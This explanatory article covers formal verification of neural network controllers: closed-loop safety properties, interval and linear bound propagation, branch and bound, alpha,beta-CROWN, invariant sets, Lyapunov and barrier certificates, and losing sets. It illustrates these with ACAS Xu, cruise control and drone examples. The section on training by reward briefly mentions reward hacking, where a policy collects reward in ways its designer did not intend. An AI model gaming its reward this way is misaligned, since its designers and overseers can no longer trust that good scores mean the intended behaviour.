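# Verifying neural network controllers: guarantees on all inputs and coverage of the input space

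## Neural network controllers and the properties asked of them

A neural network controller is a trained neural network that chooses a machine's actions. Its input is the machine's current state, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car in front, and its output is the next action, such as how hard to brake. Many of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, where researchers call them policies. Engineers use them for drones, cars and legged robots because a network can learn behaviour that nobody knows how to write down as rules. But nobody can read that behaviour off the network as rules, so it is hard to be sure what the machine will do in a state that no one has tried.

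Formal verification tries to settle such questions by proof. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a precise requirement, called a property, and tries to prove or refute that the property holds for every input in a stated set. That set may be the whole input space, which is usually a box with a range for each variable, such as a gap between 0 and 100 metres and a speed between 0 and 40 metres per second. Testing can't cover the infinitely many states in the box, but a proof can, at least in principle. In practice, verifiers often fail to prove or refute properties of trained controllers, so much research goes into training controllers that are easier to verify and measuring how much of the input space the proofs cover.

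### The controller and its loop

Write x for the state and π for the controller, so that π(x) is the action. The function π is long but simple. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a plain nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second function, f, stands for the physics: it takes a state and an action to the state one time step later. Together they make the closed loop:

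x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

A controller's outputs help determine its later inputs, whereas an image classifier's answer on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, and the network brakes at 2 metres per second squared. One second later, the network's input is a gap of 36 metres and a closing speed of 3 metres per second. Without braking, it would have been 35 and 5. Gusts and wet roads also affect the next state. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) models such effects with a disturbance term that may take any value in a given set, so one state leads to a set of possible next states and a proof has to cover all of them.

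Researchers often use the same few test systems. One is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed a prototype consisting of 45 small networks that turn five numbers about two aircraft into one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Another is adaptive cruise control, in which a car must keep a safe distance from a lead car that brakes. A third is a drone, usually a simulated quadrotor like the one in *POLAR* (2021), which has 12 state variables and a network that updates its commands every tenth of a second.

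These problems are small. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods which track sets of states through the closed loop have mostly succeeded only in small simulated domains, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. ACAS Xu, with 186 pairs of network and property, is still a benchmark in the field's annual contest, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

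### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning the network learns by trial. It acts, usually in a simulator, and at each step a reward function written by the designer returns a number: something positive for progress, something large and negative for a crash. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total, which Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, writes as a discounted sum:

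E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ]

Here γ is typically a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The algorithm estimates this expectation from sampled runs. A state that no run visited adds nothing to the estimate, and the network's action there comes from weights tuned for other states. That action may well be sensible, since networks do generalise, but training gives no direct information about it.

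A high average does not rule out disasters in the sampled states either. Suppose an ordinary run earns 100 points, a crash earns minus 1,000, and the controller crashes once in 100,000 runs. The crashes lower the average by about 0.011 points, too little to notice amid the ordinary variation between training runs. A policy can also collect reward in a way its designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Manganaris and colleagues list this among the reasons why reward functions alone give no guarantee.

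Some controllers in this literature were trained without reinforcement learning. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, compress a lookup table of more than two gigabytes into less than three megabytes. They were also trained on finitely many examples, so it is likewise uncertain whether they behave correctly on inputs between those examples.

### One decision or a whole run

A property consists of an input set and a requirement. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write it as an implication that if x lies in the input set X, then the network's output lies in Y, the set of acceptable outputs. Changing X changes the property, so "brakes in time at up to 20 metres per second" and "brakes in time at up to 30" are separate claims, and a controller can satisfy the first but fail the second.

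The simplest properties concern a single decision. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call these step-wise and give the example of a robot that steers by lidar, a laser range sensor. The network scores three actions, forward, left and right, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. X is a small box around the sensor reading for an obstacle straight ahead, wide enough to allow for sensor noise. For every reading in the box, the larger of the two turning scores must exceed the score for forward. The verifier needs only the network and the box, not a model of the physics, which is a large part of why step-wise verification is the most mature branch of the field.

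A multi-step property concerns whole runs of the closed loop. It starts from a set X₀ of initial states and a set A of states to avoid, such as collisions:

for every x(0) in X₀ and every t from 0 to T, x(t) is not in A

The number T is the horizon. A proof for 50 steps does not cover step 51, although some methods aim for a guarantee with no time limit. One can check such a property using reachable sets. R₀ is X₀, R₁ contains every state that the loop can be in one step later, R₂ contains every state after two steps, and so on. If none of these sets intersects A, no run collides. Everett points out that simulating many runs is no substitute, because the sample can miss states that the system can reach. Many multi-step properties add a goal, such as requiring every run to reach a target region before the horizon.

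A controller can satisfy the property at every decision and still crash. For example, the lidar robot may obey the rule by turning left in front of a pillar until the pillar is no longer straight ahead. Forward is now permitted, so the robot drives forward and hits the pillar with its right side. The robot can also crash if it is moving so fast that, by the time an obstacle is near enough for the reading to fall inside X, no turn is sharp enough to miss it.

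ACAS Xu is a real example of both. Katz and colleagues proved two properties for 42 of the networks, each stating that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) then analysed the networks in a closed loop with the motion of the aircraft. Its assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran searched backwards from near-collisions (less than 500 feet of horizontal separation at the same altitude) for a legitimate starting state that led to one, and usually found one within a minute.

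In one of Bak and Tran's examples, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. In a less excusable failure, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into that path. In a third, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the measured angle to the intruder wraps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump in the input causes the flip. A step-wise check on a box of similar readings would have trouble catching it, because the readings before and after the jump lie at opposite ends of the input space.

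The same work shows how much a guarantee can depend on the input set. Bak and Tran proved that no collisions occur in a version of the system that rounds the state to a grid before the network runs, provided the system's own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. When they tried speeds of 950 to 1,000 instead, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second.

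### Every input and most inputs

All the properties so far have the form "for all x in X". A weaker claim has the form "for most x in X":

- for all x in X, the property holds at x
- for at least a share 1 − ε of X, the property holds at x

One bad input makes the first claim false. The second claim can still hold, because a single point has no volume, and a region of bad inputs around it only matters if it takes up more than ε of the whole space. Coverage figures give the share of an input space that researchers have proved or tested safe, so figures below 100% belong with the second form.

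Bak and Tran also simulated ACAS Xu from starting states drawn uniformly at random, in batches of 1.5 million, the number of encounters in an earlier safety evaluation of the system. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, or roughly one in 88,000 runs. The system therefore appears to satisfy the property that at least 99.99% of starting states are safe, but it violates the property that all of them are. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, the average fell to 0.07 collisions per batch, so a tester who ran only one batch would probably have found no collisions, even though the system can collide.

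The sample was also misleading about which conditions are dangerous. Across 150 million same-altitude simulations, the highest speed of the system's own aircraft in any collision was 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

A claim that a property holds for most inputs can still be useful, because it is the only claim available for many machines and an operator may reasonably accept a very small ε. But the claim depends on how the inputs are weighted, and a uniform sample from a box can differ greatly from the states an aircraft encounters in service.

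### Proved, refuted, unknown

Given a network and a property, a verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds for every input in X. "Refuted" comes with a counterexample, an input at which the property fails. "Unknown" means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample, often because it ran out of time. The terms vary between authors. Many tools search for an input that violates the property, so a result of "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists and the property holds.

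Katz and colleagues got all three answers on ACAS Xu. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks, and verification timed out on the other 4. They refuted another property, about which advisories may follow a weak left turn, and the counterexample confirmed a fault already suspected from simulations. A further property failed on 35 networks, but the engineers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. A refutation shows that a network violates a requirement, but people still have to work out which of the two is wrong.

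A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. A sound verifier is not necessarily useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier may take too long to be practical. Definitions vary, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), for example, defines completeness only by whether the verifier recognises every true property as true. Testing and other searches for failures can return "refuted", but should return "unknown" if they find none.

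Soundness is the more important of the two for safety, and the competition's scoring reflects that. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong result loses 150. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proofs are harder to check, and when tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. Even checking a counterexample is not exact, because computers round numbers and two programs can get slightly different outputs from the same network. Rounding also affects proofs. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation does not guarantee soundness because it uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, even though the underlying method is sound.

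A verifier often returns "unknown" because it compares the unsafe outputs with an over-approximation of the outputs that the network can produce from X. An over-approximation is a simpler set that contains every true output and usually some extra ones. Many verifiers use one because computing the exact set takes a lot of computation. The usual way to get an over-approximation is bound propagation, which pushes ranges of values through the network layer by layer.

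Take a braking controller whose command runs from 0 to 1, and a region of states in which any command below 0.3 is unsafe:

| Computed range of commands | Relation to the unsafe set | Conclusion for the region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.80 | misses it | safe throughout |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | lies wholly inside it | unsafe throughout |
| 0.25 to 0.80 | overlaps it in part | unresolved |

In the last row, the network may really brake at 0.26 somewhere in the region, or its true minimum may be 0.35, with the rest of the range a product of the loose calculation. The computed range is not enough to tell which. Marzari and colleagues define the reachability test as returning "violate" if and only if the output set lies inside the unsafe set. Containment does imply a violation, but a violation does not require containment, since a single unsafe output in an exact output set is enough to refute the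 property. If the output set is an over-approximation, a partial overlap is inconclusive, and the verifier has to split the region into smaller pieces and try again, or stop without an answer.

### A map of the methods

The survey by Marzari and colleagues is still a useful overview of the field. It sorts methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they consider one decision or many steps, and how strong their guarantees are (sound and complete, sound only, or probabilistic). It separately covers methods that enumerate failures. These compute, exactly or approximately, the set of all inputs in X that lead to an unsafe output, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer for the whole of X.

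Only one of the formal tools in the survey's main table covers multiple steps. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall at every step and so forces the system towards its target. The other formal tools are all step-wise. As the ACAS Xu case shows, avoiding a collision depends on multiple steps, so the strongest and best-developed tools mostly verify something narrower than whether an aircraft will avoid a collision. Many closed-loop methods still build on these tools, because any proof about a run has to account for what the network does at each step.

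## How a verifier proves a property for every input

A verifier covers infinitely many inputs by bounding the network's output over a whole box of inputs at once, as in the braking example above. The calculation is finite because two numbers per input variable describe the box, and a few more per unit describe the values that unit can take.

A tiny network with one input is enough to show how this works:

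y = p − 2q, where p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

The property is y ≤ 1.2. As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 at x = 2. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds. A sketch of the graph shows this here, but nobody can sketch the graph of a controller with a dozen inputs and hundreds of units, so a verifier needs rules that work for any network.

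### Interval bounds

The simplest form of bound propagation uses one range per variable. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between l and u, and the layer multiplies them by weights W and adds constants b. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, gives the new range as

lower end = W⁺·l + W⁻·u + b

upper end = W⁺·u + W⁻·l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A negative weight turns large inputs into small outputs, which is why the two ends swap. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends.

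In the example, x runs from 0 to 2, so p lies between 0 and 2. The input to q runs from −1 to 1, so q lies between 0 and 1. The largest value of p − 2q that these ranges allow is 2 − 2·0 = 2. That exceeds 1.2, so the answer is "unknown".

No input gives y = 2. The bound combines the value of p at x = 2 with a value of q that occurs only when x is at most 1. Interval bounds don't account for p and q depending on the same x, so they get looser with every layer. They tighten as the box shrinks, and at a single point they equal the true output.

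### Branch and bound

A verifier can therefore cut an unresolved box into pieces and bound each piece again, a method called branch and bound. Cutting at x = 1 proves the property on the left half immediately. On the right half, a box from a to b has p ≤ b and q ≥ a − 1, so the bound is y ≤ b − 2a + 2.

| Box for x | Largest p | Smallest q | Bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | unknown, split |
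| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | proved |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | unknown, split |
| 1 to 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | proved |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | proved |
| 1.6 to 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | proved |

The four proved boxes cover every x from 0 to 2, so the property holds on the whole interval. These cuts were chosen by hand. A program that always halves the box needs four boxes on the right instead of three, and the smallest ones lie next to x = 1, where y comes closest to the limit.

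The bounds in the table leave little margin for rounding error. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, the bound for the box from 1.2 to 1.6 is 1.2000000000000002, so a real program would have to split that box again. Placing the cuts at 1.15 and 1.45 instead avoids the problem.

Splitting can also go on forever. The property y ≤ 1 is also true, but interval bounds can never prove it, because the upper bound on a box from 1 to b is b, which is above 1 however short the box is. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a naive splitting program keeps splitting forever in this way at a decision boundary.

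If a bug in the splitting code loses a piece of the input box, the verifier may report a proof for a region that it never checked. Davis and colleagues modelled the splitting engine of a verifier called VERAPAK in Dafny, a language for machine-checked proofs about programs. They proved that the engine stops even if every query returns "unknown", and that the pieces together make up the original region. The model uses exact real numbers, but the actual program is written in Python and uses floating-point numbers, so they also tested the program on many generated inputs.

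### Linear bounds

With tighter bounds on each piece of the input region, the verifier needs to split the region into fewer pieces. Linear bounds improve on intervals by enclosing each unit's activation function between two straight lines, so the resulting bounds still depend on the input x.

Take a ReLU unit whose input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is active and its output is exactly z. If u is at most 0, the output is exactly 0. Only when the range straddles zero does the verifier have to approximate. It then uses

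α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the origin, on or below the graph.

On the right half of the example, where x runs from 1 to 2, both units are active, so y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is never above 1. The linear bound proves the property on this half in one step, where intervals needed three boxes, and it also proves the stricter property y ≤ 1.

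It is even possible to avoid splitting altogether. Over the whole range from 0 to 2, p is active but q may be on or off. Replacing q by its lower line gives

y ≤ x − 2α(x − 1) = (1 − 2α)·x + 2α

With α = 0 or α = 1, the largest value of the right-hand side is 2, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel, so y ≤ 1 everywhere. Any α from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough to prove the limit of 1.2.

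Every choice of α gives a true bound, so a program can search for an α that gives a tighter bound without losing soundness. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used gradients for this search, tightening linear bounds within branch and bound on parallel hardware.

For a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works back, replacing each unit with one of its lines until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where a unit's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative (as with −2q above). The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose largest value over a box is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the larger result. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation required to that of an ordinary gradient calculation.

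### alpha,beta-CROWN

The verifier alpha,beta-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues ranked first in the 2026 competition, combines these linear bounds with branch and bound. In its name, alpha refers to the slopes described above and beta to a way of handling splits on units.

A verifier can also split on whether a unit is active or off, instead of cutting the input box. In the example, splitting on q is the same as cutting at x = 1. But with more inputs, the part of the box where a unit is active is usually not a box, and ordinary bound propagation cannot take the new boundary into account. In the example's active case, y = 2 − x, but bounding this over the original box from 0 to 2 gives only y ≤ 2, because the calculation still allows x = 0.

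Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding a multiple of the split condition to the bound. In the active case x − 1 is never negative, so for any β ≥ 0

y ≤ 2 − x + β·(x − 1)

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 1 for every x, and the bound is exact again. As with α, every permitted value of β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune all of them using gradients. Older verifiers solved a linear program for each case instead. On standard image-classification benchmarks, the new method was up to a thousand times faster.

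Once the verifier has split on every unit that could be on or off, the network is linear in each remaining case, so the verifier no longer needs to approximate it. This makes the method complete, but each unit it splits on can double the number of cases.

For control problems, which tend to have few inputs, Li and colleagues mostly split the input box. They prefer to cut the variable with the largest product of its width and its coefficient in the linear bound, since cutting the longest side is often a poor choice. Suppose the gap ranges over 100 metres and the speed over 40 metres per second, with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. The products are 1 and 2, so the verifier cuts the speed range even though the gap range is numerically longer.

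A typical run has three stages:

1. The program searches for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting points, and stops if it finds one.
2. It computes one set of linear bounds for the whole box, which is sometimes enough.
3. It splits the box repeatedly, bounding tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor and looking for counterexamples in each piece.

The same propagation works outside neural networks, for sines, products and other operations, as long as the program has a line above and a line below each of them. A user can therefore combine the controller π and the physics f into one function and bound the machine's next state directly.

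### Carrying sets around the loop

One step of the closed loop maps a state x to g(x) = f(x, π(x)). To track the reachable sets, the verifier bounds g over the box X₀ of starting states, then over the resulting set, and so on up to the horizon.

Each calculation starts from the previous over-approximation, so the excess can grow quickly. Suppose a drone's height error is x metres, and each command u changes it to x + u. The controller outputs u = −0.5x, which halves the error at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, interval bounds put u between −0.5 and 0.5. If the verifier adds the two ranges as if x and u were unrelated, it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next error, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58 metres, and the true range is about ±1 millimetre.

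The calculation leaves out the controller's purpose, which is to push the drone down when it is too high and up when it is too low. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) warn about this loss of information in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*. A linear bound on the controller keeps the relation u = −0.5x, and substituting it into x + u gives the correct result, 0.5x.

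Early closed-loop tools often had large over-approximation errors, according to Manganaris and colleagues. Newer ones describe sets in ways that preserve more of these relations. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the four tools in this year's closed-loop competition. One of them, CROWN-Reach, combines linear bounds for the network with Taylor models for the physics. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the remaining error, so it keeps the link to the starting state from step to step. CROWN-Reach also splits the starting box when the result is too loose. Another tool, CORA, uses polynomial zonotopes, which are sets that can have curved sides and so fit the true reachable set more closely than a box.

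The benchmarks are still modest. In the cruise control problem, the lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly slows down, and each car's speed is known to within 0.2 metres per second. The property has to hold for 5 seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions. In another benchmark, a simplified car has to reach a target within 10 seconds from any starting position in a square only 0.05 units wide.

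### Sets that map into themselves

A cruise controller has to stay safe for the whole journey, however long that is, and no finite horizon guarantees that.

An invariant set is a set S such that g(x), the state one step after x, lies in S for every x in S. A run that starts in S therefore never leaves it. If S contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, every run is safe forever, as *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains, so the verifier only has to bound a single step.

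For the drone, the errors from −1 to 1 form an invariant set, because after one step they lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The set remains invariant if gusts shift the error by up to 0.1 metres in either direction, because the next error then lies between −0.6 and 0.6. With these gusts, the range from −0.2 to 0.2 is also invariant, but no smaller range is, so a proof can show only that the drone stays near its target height.

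The difficulty is finding S. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) tries the largest candidate, the set of all safe states, which excludes the obstacles. S usually has to be smaller than this. If the state includes speed, for example, the safe states include one where a fast car is one metre from a wall, and no controller can stop that car in time.

Harapanahalli and colleagues search for invariant boxes in continuous time. A state can only leave a box through one of its faces, so it is enough to prove that the motion on each face never points outwards. Plain boxes often fail this test. For example, if a box of positions and velocities includes positive velocities, a state at the upper limit of position with a positive velocity will leave the box whatever the controller does. The team therefore also uses slanted boxes, which can exclude states that are both far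 forward and moving forward fast. They demonstrated the method on a leader-follower system with eight state variables.

A safe invariant set can also extend a finite-time safety proof to all later times, if the reachable sets stay safe and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Many proofs describe the invariant set indirectly, with a function. A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, rather like an energy, that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, the main condition is

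V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. If this holds throughout an invariant set, V shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step, and every run in the set settles at the target. One inequality about one step replaces simulations of any length. For the drone without gusts, V(x) = x² works, because the next value of V is 0.25x² and so κ = 0.75.

The verifier still needs a box B to work on, and V may fail to shrink in the corners of that box. Li and colleagues therefore check a weaker statement. For every x in B, either

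- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) also lies in B

for some chosen level ρ. Now take any state in B with V below ρ. The next state is in B and its V is no higher, so it is below ρ again. The states in B with V below ρ therefore form an invariant set, and all of them belong to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop settles at its target.

This region can be much smaller than the box. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, used a mixed-integer solver to verify, cell by cell, that V falls at the next step throughout a box of pendulum states with an area of 576. The certified region of attraction had an average area of 132 when V was their best type of neural network and 60 when it was a plain quadratic function. Elsewhere in the box, V still falls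 at the next step, but the state may then leave the box, and the proof does not cover what happens after that.

There is a further gap close to the target, where both V and the amount by which it falls approach zero. When the drone is 1 millimetre off, x² drops by only 0.00000075 in a step, and a verifier with even slightly loose bounds cannot confirm a drop that small. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the verification. They acknowledge that the result then cannot support convergence to the target itself. Under some further conditions, it can support practical stability, which means that the state gets close to the target and stays close.

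Li and colleagues build this into their continuous-time condition by using two levels of V. They prove that every run starting below the higher level drops below the lower one in finite time and stays there. Elsewhere they use a tolerance instead. One of their code examples checks, in effect, that

V(g(x)) < 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001

This allows V to rise a little when it is already tiny. Applied repeatedly, it still forces V down to about 0.00001, provided that the run stays in the checked region. The remaining error makes little difference to collision avoidance if the neighbourhood where V is this small lies well inside the safe set and no run can jump out of it, but it does matter for a claim that the machine comes to rest exactly at the target.

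Barrier functions are for machines that have to stay safe but don't have to settle anywhere. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. In continuous time, the condition is that

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

for some α > 0 (unrelated to the slopes in alpha,beta-CROWN). Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. Some researchers verify a control barrier function instead, which only requires that some available action satisfy the inequality at each state. That proves that a safe action exists, but not that the network chooses it.

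Certificates of this kind take other forms too. Davydov, for example, used interval bounds on a partitioned box to prove that runs of a pendulum from different starting states converge towards one another. All these certificates require someone to find the right function. If the check fails, the function may be wrong even though the controller is fine, so a counterexample to the inequality does not necessarily lead to a crash. Many researchers now train the function and the controller together.

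### Unlimited safety from a check of the network alone

The methods described so far bound the network and the physics together. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) deals with them separately. It starts from a proof that a set of rules is safe, with no neural network involved. A verifier then only has to prove that the network follows the rules.

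The running example is a car approaching a lead car that drives at constant speed. A set of rules, called a control envelope, defines which accelerations are allowed in each state. Full braking is always allowed, and any other acceleration is allowed only if enough room remains.

Suppose full braking is 5 metres per second squared and the controller acts once a second. The gap is 7 metres and the car is closing at 5 metres per second. Coasting for a second would leave a gap of 2 metres, but the car would then need 2.5 metres to stop closing, so the envelope forbids it. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would leave a gap of 3 metres and a closing speed of 3 metres per second. The car would then need only 0.9 metres to stop closing, so the envelope allows it.

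After any allowed action the car still has room to avoid a collision by braking fully. The states with enough room therefore form an invariant set. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for systems that combine program steps with differential equations, and people can use it to prove that such an envelope is safe over any number of steps. Software then turns the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the chosen action. What remains for the network verifier is to show that

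for every state in the invariant set, the network's action satisfies the formula

Teuber and colleagues proved that if this step-wise property holds, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time. The lidar robot in the previous section also obeyed a step-wise rule but could still crash, because nobody had derived that rule from a proof about the robot's motion.

Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the formula includes braking distance, which depends on the square of speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a program that replaces the curved conditions with linear approximations and splits the problem into queries that existing tools can handle. When a query produces a possible counterexample, the program finds the surrounding region in which the ReLU network is exactly linear and checks the original condition there. This removes false alarms and keeps the method complete.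 Their way of splitting the problem produced about 19,000 queries for an aircraft collision avoidance system, while simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

That system gives vertical advice, such as "do not climb", and uses a different network depending on its previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues examined eight of these networks for intruders in level flight, excluding "clear of conflict" advice. They proved two safe, each in under half an hour. The other six were unsafe, with about 5,300 to 49,000 counterexample regions each. In one example, the system has told the pilot to climb and then switches to a descent, and a near collision follows 6 seconds later. The two safety proofs hold only for intruders in level flight, since the team found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

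They found a similar problem in a network they trained themselves to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

This route is attractive because one proof about the physics can serve many networks. But somebody has to produce that proof, and the guarantee applies only where the proof's model matches the real system. In the cruise control example, the proof does not cover a lead car that brakes. The envelope may also be stricter than necessary, so a harmless network can fail the check. Network size is another limit. The largest network Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 ReLU units.

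## Why a proof for every input often cannot be had

A verifier may fail to prove a safety property for three reasons, and each needs a different response:

- The property is false at some inputs, because training rewarded good average performance and the controller makes mistakes in rare states. The engineer has to retrain the controller.
- The property is true, but the verifier's bounds are too loose or the computation takes too long. The engineer needs a better verifier, more computing time or a controller that is easier to verify.
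- No controller could satisfy the property from some of the starting states. Retraining doesn't help and neither does a better verifier, so the engineer has to change the machine or weaken the property.

### One car, three kinds of failure

All three can occur in one small example. A car is closing on a lead car that drives at constant speed. The gap p ranges from 0 to 100 metres and the closing speed v from 0 to 30 metres per second. The car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared and cannot steer. With full braking it stops closing after v/5 seconds, and by then the gap has shrunk by v²/10. A collision is therefore unavoidable whenever

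p < v²/10

At 30 metres per second, for example, the car needs 90 metres to stop. The area under this curve is 30³/30 = 900, and the area of the whole box is 100 × 30 = 3,000, so the car will crash from 30% of the box whichever controller it uses.

Suppose that a trained controller never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared. It crashes whenever p < v²/8, which is about 37% of the box. From most of those states, a crash was unavoidable. The rest, which make up 7% of the box, form a thin strip just above the curve p = v²/10, where harder braking would have prevented the crash.

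Training can produce a controller like this if the reward function penalises hard braking. For example, a run might lose one point for braking at the full 5 metres per second squared and 1,000 points for a crash. If fewer than one training run in 1,000 starts in the strip, a controller that always brakes gently scores higher on average than one that always brakes hard. Braking hard only in the strip would score higher still, but the training algorithm has to learn that from the few runs that start there.

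A verifier then has to find the border between the safe and unsafe states. Suppose its bounds are perfect and it divides the box into 100 cells, each 10 metres by 3 metres per second. The curve p = v²/8 runs through 19 of them. Each of those 19 cells contains some unsafe states, so the verifier cannot prove the cell safe, and its safe states go unproved. With 10,000 cells, the curve runs through about 190, or 1.9% of the box. Using 100 times as many cells therefore reduces the area of the cells on the border to a tenth. Real bounds are looser, so verifiers also fail to prove some entirely safe cells near the border.

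### Losing sets

The states from which no controller could avoid a later violation form the losing set. One can build it backwards from the set A of states to avoid:

L(0) = A

L(k+1) = L(k), plus every state x for which f(x, u) lies in L(k) whatever the action u

L(k) then contains every state from which the machine must enter A within k steps. If disturbances also affect the motion, x is added to the set when, for every action, some disturbance leads into L(k).

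By definition, the losing set depends on the machine and its surroundings, not on the network. A wet road that halves the car's braking raises the losing share of the box from 30% to about 50%. The share also depends on the horizon. A collision within 1 second is unavoidable from about 13% of the box, and a collision within 2 seconds from about 21%. The share reaches the full 30% only at 6 seconds. A proof with a short horizon can therefore include states from which a later collision is unavoidable. For example, a car that is 60 metres behind and closing at 30 metres per second avoids a collision during two seconds of full braking. But it is then 10 metres behind, still closing at 20 metres per second, and would need 40 metres to avoid a collision.

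Published benchmarks also contain losing states. The closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe includes a vertical collision avoidance system. An aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending. At each of the next 10 one-second steps, it must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder. Neural networks choose the advisory to the pilot, and any advisory can order an upward acceleration of at most a third of gravity.

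The tools refuted this property for an aircraft that starts by descending at 28.5 feet per second. According to the benchmark's equations, no network could have passed, because even if the strongest climb begins immediately, the separation after two seconds is only 93 to 97 feet. At 25.5 feet per second, an immediate full climb still fails if the aircraft starts less than about 129.5 feet above the intruder. At 22.5 feet per second, an immediate full climb keeps the separation above 105 feet, so a good enough network could pass. The tools proved the 22.5 case safe for a pilot who always picks the middle permitted acceleration, and refuted it for a pilot who always picks the worst. Four of the five refutations in this benchmark concern starting sets that contain states from which no network could pass, so better training could have prevented only the fifth.

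### Errors that grow along a run

When a property is true, the verifier still has to keep its reachable sets small enough to prove it. Suppose that each step multiplies the error already in the set by L and adds a new error e from bounding the network and the physics. After T steps the total is

e·(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1)

If e is 1 millimetre and L is 1.1, the error is 16 millimetres after 10 steps, 1.2 metres after 50 and 138 metres after 100. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 millimetres. L depends on both the loop and how the verifier describes sets, so it can be above 1 even for a controller like the drone's, which halves the height error at every step.

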